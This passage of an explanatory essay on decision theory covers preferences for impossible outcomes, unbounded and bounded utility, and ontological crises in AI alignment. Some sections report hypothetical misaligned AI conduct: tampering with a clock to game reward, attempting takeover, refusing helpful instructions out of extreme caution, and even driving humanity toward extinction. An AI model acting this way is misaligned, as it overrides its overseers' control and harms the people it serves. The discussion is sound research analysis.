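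It seems odd, though, that a preference should disappear when an agent becomes certain it won't be satisfied. Someone who slowly gives up hope that a missing friend is alive would assign a desirability to the friend's return at every stage except the last. A defender can reply that nobody should be certain about such matters. Another option, which goes back to Karl Popper, is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that an agent can suppose something it is sure is false and ask what would follow. Desirabilities for impossible propositions would then be meaningful, but they would have to come from something other than the averaging formula, perhaps a combination rule.

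### Complete worlds or high-level events

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to argue against what Demski calls reductive utility. This is the view that a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, its preferences are a utility function on those configurations, and a computer program could calculate that function. Demski admits this may be a straw man, since nobody seems to have defended the whole view in print, but expects many people accept much of it.

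The reductive view supports the claim. It describes a world through logically independent basic statements, such as statements about particle positions. Any pattern of true and false statements then describes a world, even if it breaks the laws of physics. A utility function that covers every pattern therefore gives the unlawful ones a value too, as the plain count does for AAAA. A stricter version would treat only lawful configurations as worlds, leaving AAAA without a value.

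One of Demski's objections is that people value high-level things. If the universe consists of quarks and an agent values beauty and consciousness, its utility function must detect both in a description of quarks. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. The agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so there is no more reason for its values to be about one than the other.

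Demski also objects to the requirement that a program can calculate the utility function. A program can read only finitely many facts about a world before it gives an answer, so the remaining facts can make only a small difference. This rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an outcome is worth 10 if the agent ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program can answer 10 as soon as it finds a day when the agent presses the button. If the agent never presses it, the program searches forever without giving an answer.

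The agent can still have expectations. Suppose it begins with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will first press it on day 1, ⅛ on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, its expected utility is

20 / (1 + 2ⁿ) − 10

This is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −9.98 after ten. No observation could establish that the agent will never press the button, yet the agent has a definite attitude to that possibility.

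Demski therefore proposes that agents value events directly, and that these values only have to be coherent with one another in the way the averaging formula requires. There may be no complete worlds, because an agent can always add another detail to any situation it imagines.

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, disputed both parts of the argument. On computability, Kosoy imagines that someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of days. But the probability that it ever presses the button is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. So expectations about events can be as hard to calculate as the utilities of worlds.

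Kosoy thinks an agent with high-level values can keep a utility function if the function uses the agent's own ontology. For example, someone who cares about people has a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters, and counts anything that fits the model as a person. The agent later learns microscopic physics as a more detailed account of how the things in its original ontology behave.

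Demski answered that this is one acceptable way to avoid basing utility on microscopic facts, but doubted that any fixed ontology could capture human values. People may value beauty that nobody observes, and it is unclear what kind of object they are valuing. People also move between ontologies. Classical economics describes individuals and their pleasures, while a hippie may talk about good energy and being on the same wavelength. Combining the values in these two descriptions would take philosophical work, and Demski sees no reason to assume that this work ever ends.

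Kosoy found the example of unobserved beauty ill-defined. A person could value wild nature if "wild nature" were part of an innate ontology, but Kosoy could not make sense of anything much more abstract. Kosoy also did not see why a theory of rationality should reconcile economists with hippies. Human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so an AI should learn how they change rather than derive the changes from mathematical principles.

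In a later review, Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but argued that Jeffrey-Bolker only hints at a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how desirabilities change with new observations. Demski has since conceded that his post argues only for a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view that includes utility functions.

Kosoy's account fits the claim better than Demski's. If the ontology is fixed, the utility function can cover everything the ontology describes, and things in it can keep their values even after the agent learns they are impossible. On Demski's account, an agent cannot already have preferences about everything it could describe, because the list of describable things is never complete. The value of a beautiful tower also need not come from the values of its bricks, because the averaging formula relates the tower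 to more specific ways it could be, not to its pieces.

Kosoy's account is probably right for a machine whose designer writes its utility function, since the designer has to choose an ontology. Demski's best examples are about people, and Kosoy agrees that people are not fully coherent. We can't tell from either argument which account fits a trained system.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

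Some options are possible separately but can never be alternatives in the same choice. The philosopher John Broome calls preferences between such options nonpractical. These preferences matter to the argument of *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which defines a Humean as someone who believes that no single preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity.

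Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem to form a cycle. Maurice explains that staying home would look cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering, but not if it were Rome. He therefore has four options and ranks them consistently:

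home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

This ranking implies that Maurice prefers the first way of staying home to the last. Nobody could offer him a choice between the two, because the alternative to staying home would have to be Rome and mountaineering at once.

Broome worries that anyone could use Maurice's excuse. If people can divide options as finely as they like, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. One solution is to treat two options as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one. Another is to let Maurice divide the options but require him to be indifferent between the two ways of staying home unless he has a rational ground for preferring one. Both solutions imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which no Humean can accept. Broome concludes that even a moderate Humean must admit that "rationality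 does not constrain practical preferences".

The philosopher James Dreier defends the moderate Humean by asking Maurice about another impossible choice. If Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, Dreier thinks his preferences are rational. Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing and prefers Rome to the mountains, but she feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed home. She would probably fail Dreier's test, because she prefers skiing to staying home, yet her choices seem just as reasonable. Mamou concludes that preferences about impossible choices are sometimes evidence that a person is rational but cannot prove it.

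Maurice's nonpractical preference cannot consist in a choice, so something else must make it true that he has it. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, develop Broome's alternative to ordinary choice theory, an account that focuses on a person's psychology and reasoning. On this account, Maurice's preference could be a state of mind that never affects a choice. Thoma (2019), in *Judgementalism about normative decision theory*, discusses the more specific view that preferences are judgements about how desirable things are, all things considered. If Maurice has never thought about the two ways of staying home, he may have made no such judgement, and asking him could lead him to form one.

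The claim about building blocks suggests another answer, that a rule Maurice already has determines this preference. Staying home might be worth 5 to him, Rome 4 and mountaineering 3, with 4 points off for looking cowardly. Home instead of Rome is worth 5, and home instead of mountaineering is worth 1. These numbers explain all three of his choices and also give him the nonpractical preference.

In the four-cell case, an observer could learn nothing about AAAA from choices between legal strings. Maurice's case is easier, because any consistent ranking that fits his three choices must put "home instead of Rome" above "home instead of mountaineering", so an observer needn't know his exact rule. But this inference assumes that his preferences are transitive, which is what his excuse was meant to defend.

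No such chain of choices exists for what economists call extended preferences, which compare lives together with the personal characteristics of the people living them. Someone might prefer being a contented monk with a monk's temperament to being an ambitious banker with a banker's, but nobody ever chooses between those options. Some economists hoped to use extended preferences to compare different people's well-being. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues that their reasoning is mistaken.

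### Wishing and choosing

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that a person can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, but cannot choose them. A person can also wish for something possible that they could not bring about themselves, such as victory for a particular athlete. He held that people choose only what they think their own efforts could achieve.

Savage's theory blurs this distinction. It requires John to rank acts, which people normally choose, but he could only wish for a six-egg omelet made with a rotten egg. Maurice, likewise, can wish for one way of staying home over the other but can never choose between them. These wishes are preferences in the evaluative sense, and Aristotle's remark is no reason to think they are irrational.

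In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), Broome similarly says that rationality requires people not to intend something they believe to be impossible. For both Aristotle and Broome, the limit depends on what a person believes, so someone who thinks a potion could make people immortal can choose to search for it.

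## When impossible or unobservable goals change what an agent does

A preference about an unreachable structure affects behaviour only if some of the agent's options do better than others at bringing about that structure, or something the agent values in a similar way. Suppose an agent is certain that no row of cells will ever contain two adjacent As, and nothing it could build resembles such a row closely enough to matter to it. Then all its options are equally useless for getting AAAA. The preference is idle, however high a value the combination rule gives AAAA. (On Jeffrey's theory, certainty removes the preference altogether.)

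Many agents are not in this position, because some doubt that the law always holds and others can build an approximation or simulation of what they want. An agent can also affect things it will never observe.

### Doubt about the laws

Suppose an agent values a row of n cells by its number of As, and n is even. The best legal row alternates As and Bs and has n/2 As, while the best describable row has n. The agent thinks there is a probability p of 0.001 that someone could break the law against adjacent As. If research would reveal for certain whether this is possible, and how to do it, the expected gain from the research is

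p × (n − n/2) = pn/2

| Cells | As in the best legal row | As in the best describable row | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

If the research requires giving up one A, the agent should ignore the possibility when it has fewer than 2,000 cells and investigate when it has more, even though its values and doubts are the same in both cases. More generally, giving up c units of A is worthwhile once the number of cells, n, exceeds 2c/p. So if p is above zero, any fixed sacrifice is worthwhile for an agent with enough cells. If p were one in a billion, the agent would need more than two billion cells to justify giving up one A.

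This result depends on the research using up a fixed amount of value, however long the row is. If it used up one cell's worth of value for every thousand cells in the row, the loss would always be twice the expected gain.

Whether impossible goals change what the agent does also depends on the combination rule. Suppose the agent subtracts 0.6 for each adjacent pair of As. Adding one A to the best legal row creates one adjacent pair, for a net gain of 0.4. Each further A adds 1 but creates two more pairs, which subtract 1.2. The best illegal row is therefore only 0.4 better than the best legal one, whether the row has 4 cells or 10,000. The expected gain from research is 0.0004 at every length, so the agent never gives up an A for it, although it prefers some illegal rows to every legal one.

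In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon applies similar reasoning to physics. She imagines an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If that maximum far exceeds what the known universe could hold, a tiny probability of strange physics can dominate the AI's choices. A 10⁻²⁰ chance that a wormhole or something similar would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies is worth 10¹⁸⁰ copies in expectation, so the AI would stake everything on physics experiments.

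Salamon suggests that such an AI might be fairly cautious rather than try to seize as much of the universe as possible, because controlling twice as much of the universe doesn't make an AI twice as good at physics experiments. It could prefer a guaranteed small share to a gamble on the whole.

Salamon also considers an AI designed to care so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape. It might tamper with the clock that measures its time. If the designers gave it a more reliable measure of time, it might try to invent a time machine to return to a moment when rewards counted for more. This could happen even if time travel is impossible, as long as the AI thinks it might be possible.

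### Approximations and simulations

An agent that is certain of the law may still act on its preference if it values something similar. The child who wants the 29-point leaning tower could glue the bricks together, or build the tower in a computer game without gravity. If the child's combination rule scores only shape and colour, the glued tower is worth the full 29 points. But if the rule requires loose wooden bricks, neither substitute is worth anything as a leaning tower.

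Even a law without exceptions can allow simulations. In the world of cells, let AB stand for a simulated A and BB for a simulated B. Every coded letter ends in B, so a coded row never contains two adjacent As. Any row, legal or not, therefore has a legal code twice its length. For example, the code for AAAA is ABABABAB.

Suppose an agent gives one point for each adjacent pair of As and nothing for anything else. Every legal row is worth 0 if only real pairs count, so the agent doesn't care which one it gets. If simulated pairs count as well, a row of 10,000 cells can hold 5,000 simulated As side by side, which are worth 4,999 points. The agent then has a strong reason to fill the row with alternating As and Bs, and an observer who didn't know the code would have trouble guessing why.

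The agent's ranking of real rows doesn't determine whether it counts simulated ones. Two agents could rank all real rows, legal or illegal, the same way and still behave differently once they learned the code.

### Things the agent will never observe

To act on a preference about something unobservable, an agent needs a belief about how its actions affect that thing, but it doesn't need to see the result. Suppose a donor believes an anonymous gift would raise the probability that a stranger is happy from 0.5 to 0.6, and values the stranger's happiness at 10. The gift is worth 1 to the donor even if the donor never learns whether it helped.

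This works only if the donor values the stranger's happiness itself. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) makes an agent's utility depend entirely on what it perceives, and admits that this may be the paper's most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than about the people themselves. Such an agent would have no reason to give unless giving changed what it perceived.

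Without feedback, an agent can never be certain that it has succeeded, but it will keep trying only while another attempt is worth the resources it uses. The website If Anyone Builds It treats this uncertainty as one way for a goal to become insatiable. Suppose success is worth 100, each attempt uses resources worth 1, and each attempt halves the probability of failure, which starts at 1. The expected benefit is 50 for the first attempt, about 1.6 for the sixth and about 0.8 for the seventh, so the agent stops after six attempts, with a 1 in 64 chance that it has failed. It would continue forever only if further attempts used nothing of value, or if the value of the resources used kept falling as fast as the benefit. This could be nearly true of a machine with enormous resources and no other use for them.

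### Goals about computations and mathematical structures

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory, a way for agents to act on preferences about computations, even ones that aren't running on any physical machine. It treats the agent as a program S that receives an input and must choose an output. Any other program that runs S on the same input will get the same output from it, so the agent's choice also affects how those programs run.

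The agent, a program called S, has a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over the ways they could run. For each possible output, it estimates how the programs would run if S returned that output, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. To include ordinary preferences, Dai treats the physical universe as one more program with S inside it.

One of Dai's examples is a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is never wrong and utility equals money, an agent that would pay has an expected balance of

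½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050

while an agent that would refuse always has $100. Dai's agent therefore hands over its money after seeing heads, although it knows by then that it will never receive the $10,000. In this case, an outcome that never happens determines what the agent does. An agent that considered only the outcomes still possible after the toss would keep its money.

Dai goes further and suggests that, by default, an agent should have preferences about all mathematical structures. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically. Dai argues that we can't rule this out, and that we may also care about some mathematical structures directly, whether or not they exist physically. An agent with these preferences can value AAAA even if a physical law makes it impossible to build, because a row of four As is a mathematical object in any world.

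Most preferences of this kind would still not change what the agent does. The agent can influence only the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions, and only if it can reason about them. Its decisions don't affect whether pi is rational, for example. But a program could run S and then write AAAA if S gives a certain output, and BBBB otherwise. What this program would write depends on the agent's decision, even if nobody ever runs it.

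An agent with such goals would plausibly want computing power more than any particular physical pattern, because it would need to work out which structures depend on its decisions. An agent that wanted as many molecules of a certain shape as possible would also use computers, but would eventually turn most of its matter into those molecules.

How much computing power the agent wanted would depend on exactly what it valued. If it wanted physical machines to run certain simulations, it would always have a use for another machine. Running the programs would add nothing it valued if it cared about them only as abstract objects, and it might then stop wanting more computers once further reasoning no longer changed its decisions.

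Dai leaves two major problems unsolved. One is how an agent should handle uncertainty about mathematical facts, for which Dai assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine". The other is how to translate people's vague preferences into preferences about programs. The proposal is also a design for an agent, so we can't infer from it whether training would ever produce one with such goals.

### Goals with no best outcome

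A row of fixed length always has a best arrangement, even if the law forbids it. If the agent can keep adding cells, there is no best row, so the goal is open-ended, like that of the child with an unlimited supply of bricks.

Limiting the value of outcomes doesn't guarantee a best option either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can either wait or press a button at each step. Only the first press earns a reward, which is 1 − 1/t if the agent presses at step t. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99, so pressing one step later is always better. But an agent that always waits gets nothing. No policy is optimal, even though the reward never reaches 1.

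The difficulty comes from a jump in value. For the first million steps, pressing the button after a million steps looks the same as never pressing it, yet one is worth almost 1 and the other 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous, meaning that histories that match for long enough have nearly equal utility. Their proof covers a version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Discounting the button's reward by 10 per cent per step makes utility continuous, and the best time to press is then step 4.

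Continuity excludes some values that people might well have. In Demski's example, the preference for pressing a button at least once is discontinuous. Wyeth and Hutter restrict their agents to preferences about events at finite times, because goals that depend on an entire infinite future often have no optimal policy.

### Unbounded utility

Unbounded utility creates a more basic problem for an agent that considers every computable possibility. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc considers an agent that enters a number into an unknown environment and cares about the number that comes out. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each probability. De Blanc proves that a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities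 for this agent if and only if it is bounded.

The 2009 paper extends this to an agent that acts and perceives repeatedly, and whose utility depends on its whole sequence of perceptions. If a program can take any number and find perceptions that guarantee more utility than that, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

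Expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible environment. The sum can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, and here some of them don't, because short programs can produce enormous numbers. If each extra bit halves a program's probability, a 1,000-bit program has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, but 1,000 bits are more than enough to specify a number such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

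De Blanc's proof makes this precise in four steps:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number produced by any of the first n programs that stop. No program can calculate B, and B exceeds every computable function infinitely often.
2. A program can calculate lower limits on the probabilities of the environments, so it can also calculate how fast utility would have to grow to cancel them out. B exceeds this growth rate infinitely often.
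3. For each of these cases, de Blanc constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and gives it at least B(n) utility. Its probability multiplied by its utility is at least 1.
4. There are infinitely many such terms, so the sum can't settle on a finite number.

Further observations don't help, because the same construction works again with the new data.

This complicates the argument that an agent should eventually spend resources investigating the law against adjacent As. That argument considered only two possibilities, that the law can be broken and that it can't. Under de Blanc's assumptions, investigating and not investigating might both have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities would not give the agent a reason to choose either. An agent that considered only a limited list of possibilities would get a finite answer, but adding one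 more extreme possibility could change that answer completely.

*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* gives a theory that can decide some cases where expected utility is infinite or undefined. It starts from the principle that an act is better than any act it dominates, and adds conditions for when an agent should be indifferent. For example, an agent could prefer an act that gives it one more A in every possible environment. Research into the law is harder to judge by dominance, because it leaves the agent worse off if the law turns out to be unbreakable.

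De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the result. The agent could consider fewer environments, or have a utility function that no program can calculate. It could also value something other than its perceptions. The theorem doesn't apply to such agents, though de Blanc thinks the argument might extend to some of them. The simplest solution is a bounded utility function, which always has a finite expected value.

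The exception for agents that don't value perceptions covers an agent that cares about towers or strangers. But if that agent values a row of As in the world and thinks every computable world is possible, a similar problem seems likely, because a short program can describe a world with an enormous row as easily as it can describe an enormous reward.

### Bounded and satiable utility

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value resources according to a bounded function. Its main example, where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, is

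u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The first $100 adds about 0.63, and any amount beyond that adds less than 0.37.

If we apply the same function to the number of As, the agent loses interest in the law. With 10,000 cells, doubling the number of As from 5,000 to 10,000 adds only about 2 × 10⁻²² to the agent's utility. If the chance of breaking the law is 0.001, giving up one A loses more than ten times the utility the agent expects to gain from research, however long the row is. The agent would give up one A for research only if it thought this chance was at least about 1 per cent. Bounded utility therefore stops very unlikely possibilities from dominating the agent's choices, but a moderately likely one can still affect them.

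The drawback is that the agent turns down gambles most people would accept. Forethought calculates that its example AI would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of the whole universe. Forethought sees this as useful, because a misaligned AI like this would rather accept a small payment than attempt a takeover that might fail. It would still attempt a takeover if it thought that was more likely to succeed than people were to pay.

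Another drawback is that possible disasters can dominate the agent's decisions, because the function has an upper limit but no lower one. For example, u(−1,000) is about −22,000. Forethought gives the example of an AI that values only human welfare and has this attitude to risk. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly, because of a tiny chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. De Blanc's results also cover utility that is unbounded below, so an upper limit alone doesn't guarantee a finite expected utility if things can get worse without limit. Adding a lower limit would solve this, but the agent would then be almost indifferent between a terrible outcome and a far worse one.

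A goal can be bounded without being satiable. Under Forethought's function, another dollar always adds some value, whereas an AI that wants up to 1,000 copies of a genome gains nothing from another copy once it has 1,000. Salamon points out that an AI with a small enough maximum would prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it. However, if the AI can't be sure how many copies of the genome exist, it may keep working to make certain, as the agent with no feedback did.

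These arguments describe agents that maximise expected utility, which trained agents may not do. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agents had three needs that grew over time, and they earned a reward for relieving them. This reward could not exceed 0.75 per episode, less than an agent could earn in total by completing the task. When Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

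The best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and still complete the task, so the failure came from the learning process rather than the reward. In this case, a limit on the reward wasn't enough to make the agents do what the reward favoured. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each reset got them to do the task again in every run.

Language models have related problems. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that models given biological or economic goals systematically fail in ways that resemble runaway optimisation. Some of these goals have a target level, and exceeding it is as bad as falling short.

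A learned attitude to risk may also carry over only partly to larger stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with astronomically large stakes. Before training, the model chose the safe option in 2.45 per cent of the high-stakes cases. Afterwards it did so in about 46 to 67 per cent, depending on the training method, so it still chose the risky option in about a third or more of them.

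## Thought experiments: ghosts, diamonds and revised physics

An agent may value ghosts, or atoms it believes are basic, and then learn that ghosts don't exist or that atoms aren't basic. This is an ontological crisis, like that of the child with the magic bricks, and it isn't obvious what the agent would then prefer. Most work on this question consists of thought experiments about what an imagined agent would want after such a discovery.

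### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* begins with an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The person would prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the two worlds similarly. If pictures from other worlds show mass graves in news reports, and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

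The AI has learned how good each world seems to the person, but the person cares about how good it is. To separate the two, Wentworth models the person as an agent whose world-model is a causal network, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. If X stands for all the variables and u for the utility function, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[u(X) | do(a)]

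This is the utility the agent expects, under its own model, if it does a. The agent can estimate this quantity, but u(X) itself depends on the true values of the variables, most of which the agent never observes.

Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. There is a fact about this, though the one hoping may never learn it. A person's model of the world may not contain a separate variable for a stranger they will never meet until that variable is needed. Wentworth compares this to a program that computes a value only when it needs it. With ghosts, there may be nothing in the world for the variable to describe.

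In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a square-root function that receives a word. Wentworth thinks that people make a similar mistake when they talk about their values "actually being satisfied", because their values take variables in their world-models as inputs, and the world itself isn't divided into those variables. Yet people who value the happiness of ghosts want ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, if anything, corresponds to each variable, and to say what "corresponds" means.

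"Type error" seems too strong for many of these cases. As Wentworth notes, even an alien with a very different world-model could recognise the pattern that people call a tree, because examining one tree tells you something about others. Once we match the variable to that pattern, it makes sense to ask whether a wish about trees has come true. We can ask the same about a wish for a perpetual motion machine, because its wheels and weights exist even though physics forbids what they are supposed to do. The difficulty is greatest when the building blocks do not exist.

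The AI could ask people to rank its actions instead of pictures of worlds, but Wentworth doubts this would work. People can't predict all the effects of an action, and their models may be wrong. Some actions may not fit their models, as premodern thinkers might have had no way to represent genetic engineering. A combination rule can't value such actions, because it gives values only to what the agent's ontology can describe.

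### Learning that there are no ghosts

In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski points out that caring about whether ghosts are happy seems harmless at first, because nobody has to worry about their happiness if there aren't any. If someone is certain that ghosts don't exist, this preference doesn't affect their choices, and their other values still guide them.

Demski therefore gives the ghosts a larger role. Imagine someone who tries above all to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explains honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives by what the ghosts want. Even this causes no difficulty if the person's existing beliefs and values settle how they should react to the news. The difficulty arises if they wouldn't trust their own first reaction and would want to think carefully about it. Demski describes three possible reactions:

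1. Drop the explanations about ghosts and keep the values as intact as possible.
2. Drop every value that depended on those explanations and keep the rest, such as pleasure, beauty and dancing.
3. Keep some of the values and drop others, perhaps by working out which ones the person would have acquired anyway.

Suppose the person gives 5 points to a day of honesty and 3 to burning incense, both for the ghosts' sake, and 2 to an evening of dancing because it is fun.

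| | Honesty | Incense | Dancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| First reaction | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second reaction | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Third reaction (one version) | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Nobody could predict the reaction from the person's earlier choices, because all three reactions are consistent with how the person behaved while believing in ghosts. A complete combination rule would determine the reaction in advance by giving a value to honesty in a world without ghosts. Demski's example suggests that people may not have such a rule, or may not endorse the one they have.

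One commenter on Demski's post thought the example was contrived. Most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would go on protecting their family much as before. Another commenter added that people who burn incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in with their neighbours, or because they like incense. Since there are no ghosts, something else must cause the behaviour, and that cause may be partly a value.

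These replies are plausible for most people most of the time. But LessWrong's *Ontological crisis*, an entry on a forum that has hosted much of this debate, gives a familiar exception. A believer who loses faith in God may find that many of their goals no longer make sense, and may have to reconstruct their preferences. (The researcher Thane Ruthenis has an account of how an agent might rebuild its values after a concept fails.)

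Less dramatic cases may be common. Demski's example is depression. Many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, but people talk about it as a single hidden condition. Linking five problems to each other takes ten connections, while linking each of them to one hidden variable takes five. A brain might use the hidden variable because it is simpler, and the person might then want to get rid of "depression" as though it were something separate from the problems.

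An AI that understood the five problems in detail might have no variable for depression. Demski suggests that it should use whatever model people believe tracks depression well. It shouldn't persuade people that they are cured, and it would help them less if it used their own cruder model. A patient may trust an expert psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are more than their own, even if they can't understand the psychiatrist's theory. The patient can then keep caring about depression after giving up their own concept of it. However, they still need some idea of what would make one account of depression better than another, and Demski thinks this is partly for people to decide, because the hidden variable may not exist.

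### Counting carbon atoms

Diamond seems easier to define than ghosts or depression. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power that is meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The article defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

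The agent's designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The agent's world-model represents each atom as a number for its element (6 for carbon) followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

This rule already gives value to things its designers may not have had in mind. Neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has molecules with one carbon atom in the middle and four around it, and only the middle atom counts as diamond. In a large diamond nearly every atom counts, so an agent with a limited supply of carbon would still prefer to make diamond. But it would rather have a tank of neopentane than the same amount of carbon in the form of graphite, where each atom has only three neighbours.

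The agent then discovers nuclear and quantum physics.

| Part of the goal | In the old theory | In the new theory | What happens to its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atom | A basic object, type 6 | A nucleus with six protons, and its electrons | Carries over if the agent treats the two as the same thing |
| Heavy carbon | No separate category | Six protons and extra neutrons | Unclear |
| Bond | Present or absent | Electrons shared to varying degrees | Clear in ordinary diamond, unclear in borderline cases |

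The common-sense response is to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this "utility rebinding". If it works, the agent still values the same diamonds, because the same stones count as diamonds under both theories.

Carbon-14 is a harder case. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old rule would have counted it, because the old theory didn't distinguish it from ordinary carbon, but the agent might now decide that it had only cared about the ordinary kind. If carbon-14 isn't carbon, replacing one ordinary atom deep inside a diamond with carbon-14 lowers the count by five, because the new atom doesn't count and the four atoms next to it each lose a carbon neighbour.

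The agent could know all the physics of carbon-14 and still have to decide whether to value it. Arbital compares this to deciding how much people should care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, they have to decide how much to value an animal that has only some of these. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of brains will include or exclude chimpanzees, so choosing one is partly a decision about values.

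An agent could face this problem long before it revised its model of physics. If it found a more efficient way to store its model of diamonds, the number 6 might no longer stand for carbon, and the utility function would count something else.

### De Blanc's procedure

According to Arbital, nobody has a candidate formula for utility rebinding. For much simpler worlds, though, de Blanc proposed a procedure in 2011. Each world has a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on the new state. Chance can also affect the new state and the sensation.

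An ontology therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities for each action and a table of the probabilities of sensations in each state. The agent has an old ontology, O₀, and a utility function U₀ on its states. It now believes a new ontology, O₁, which has different states but the same actions and sensations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a map φ that matches each new state to one or more old states, with a probability for each.
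2. Choose a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. It doesn't have to be an exact inverse of φ.
3. Adjust both maps until each ontology simulates the other as well as possible. To predict the result of an action in the new ontology, for example, translate the current state into the old ontology, predict the result there, and translate it back.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it matches, weighted by their probabilities.

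Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the old and new transition tables for action x, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of sensations. Step 3 then minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first two terms measure how badly the old ontology simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an approximation q is from a true probability distribution p:

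D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence between p and q is zero if they are identical and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For a whole table, de Blanc adds up the divergences for all its states.

The procedure depends only on how the states behave, not on their names. De Blanc also wanted it to match the two ontologies perfectly if they have the same structure, and almost perfectly if their structures are nearly the same.

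In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small changes that lowered the total. It found several solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the matches below. For comparison, the last column adds a second goal, which is to stand on the third square of the old corridor.

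| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

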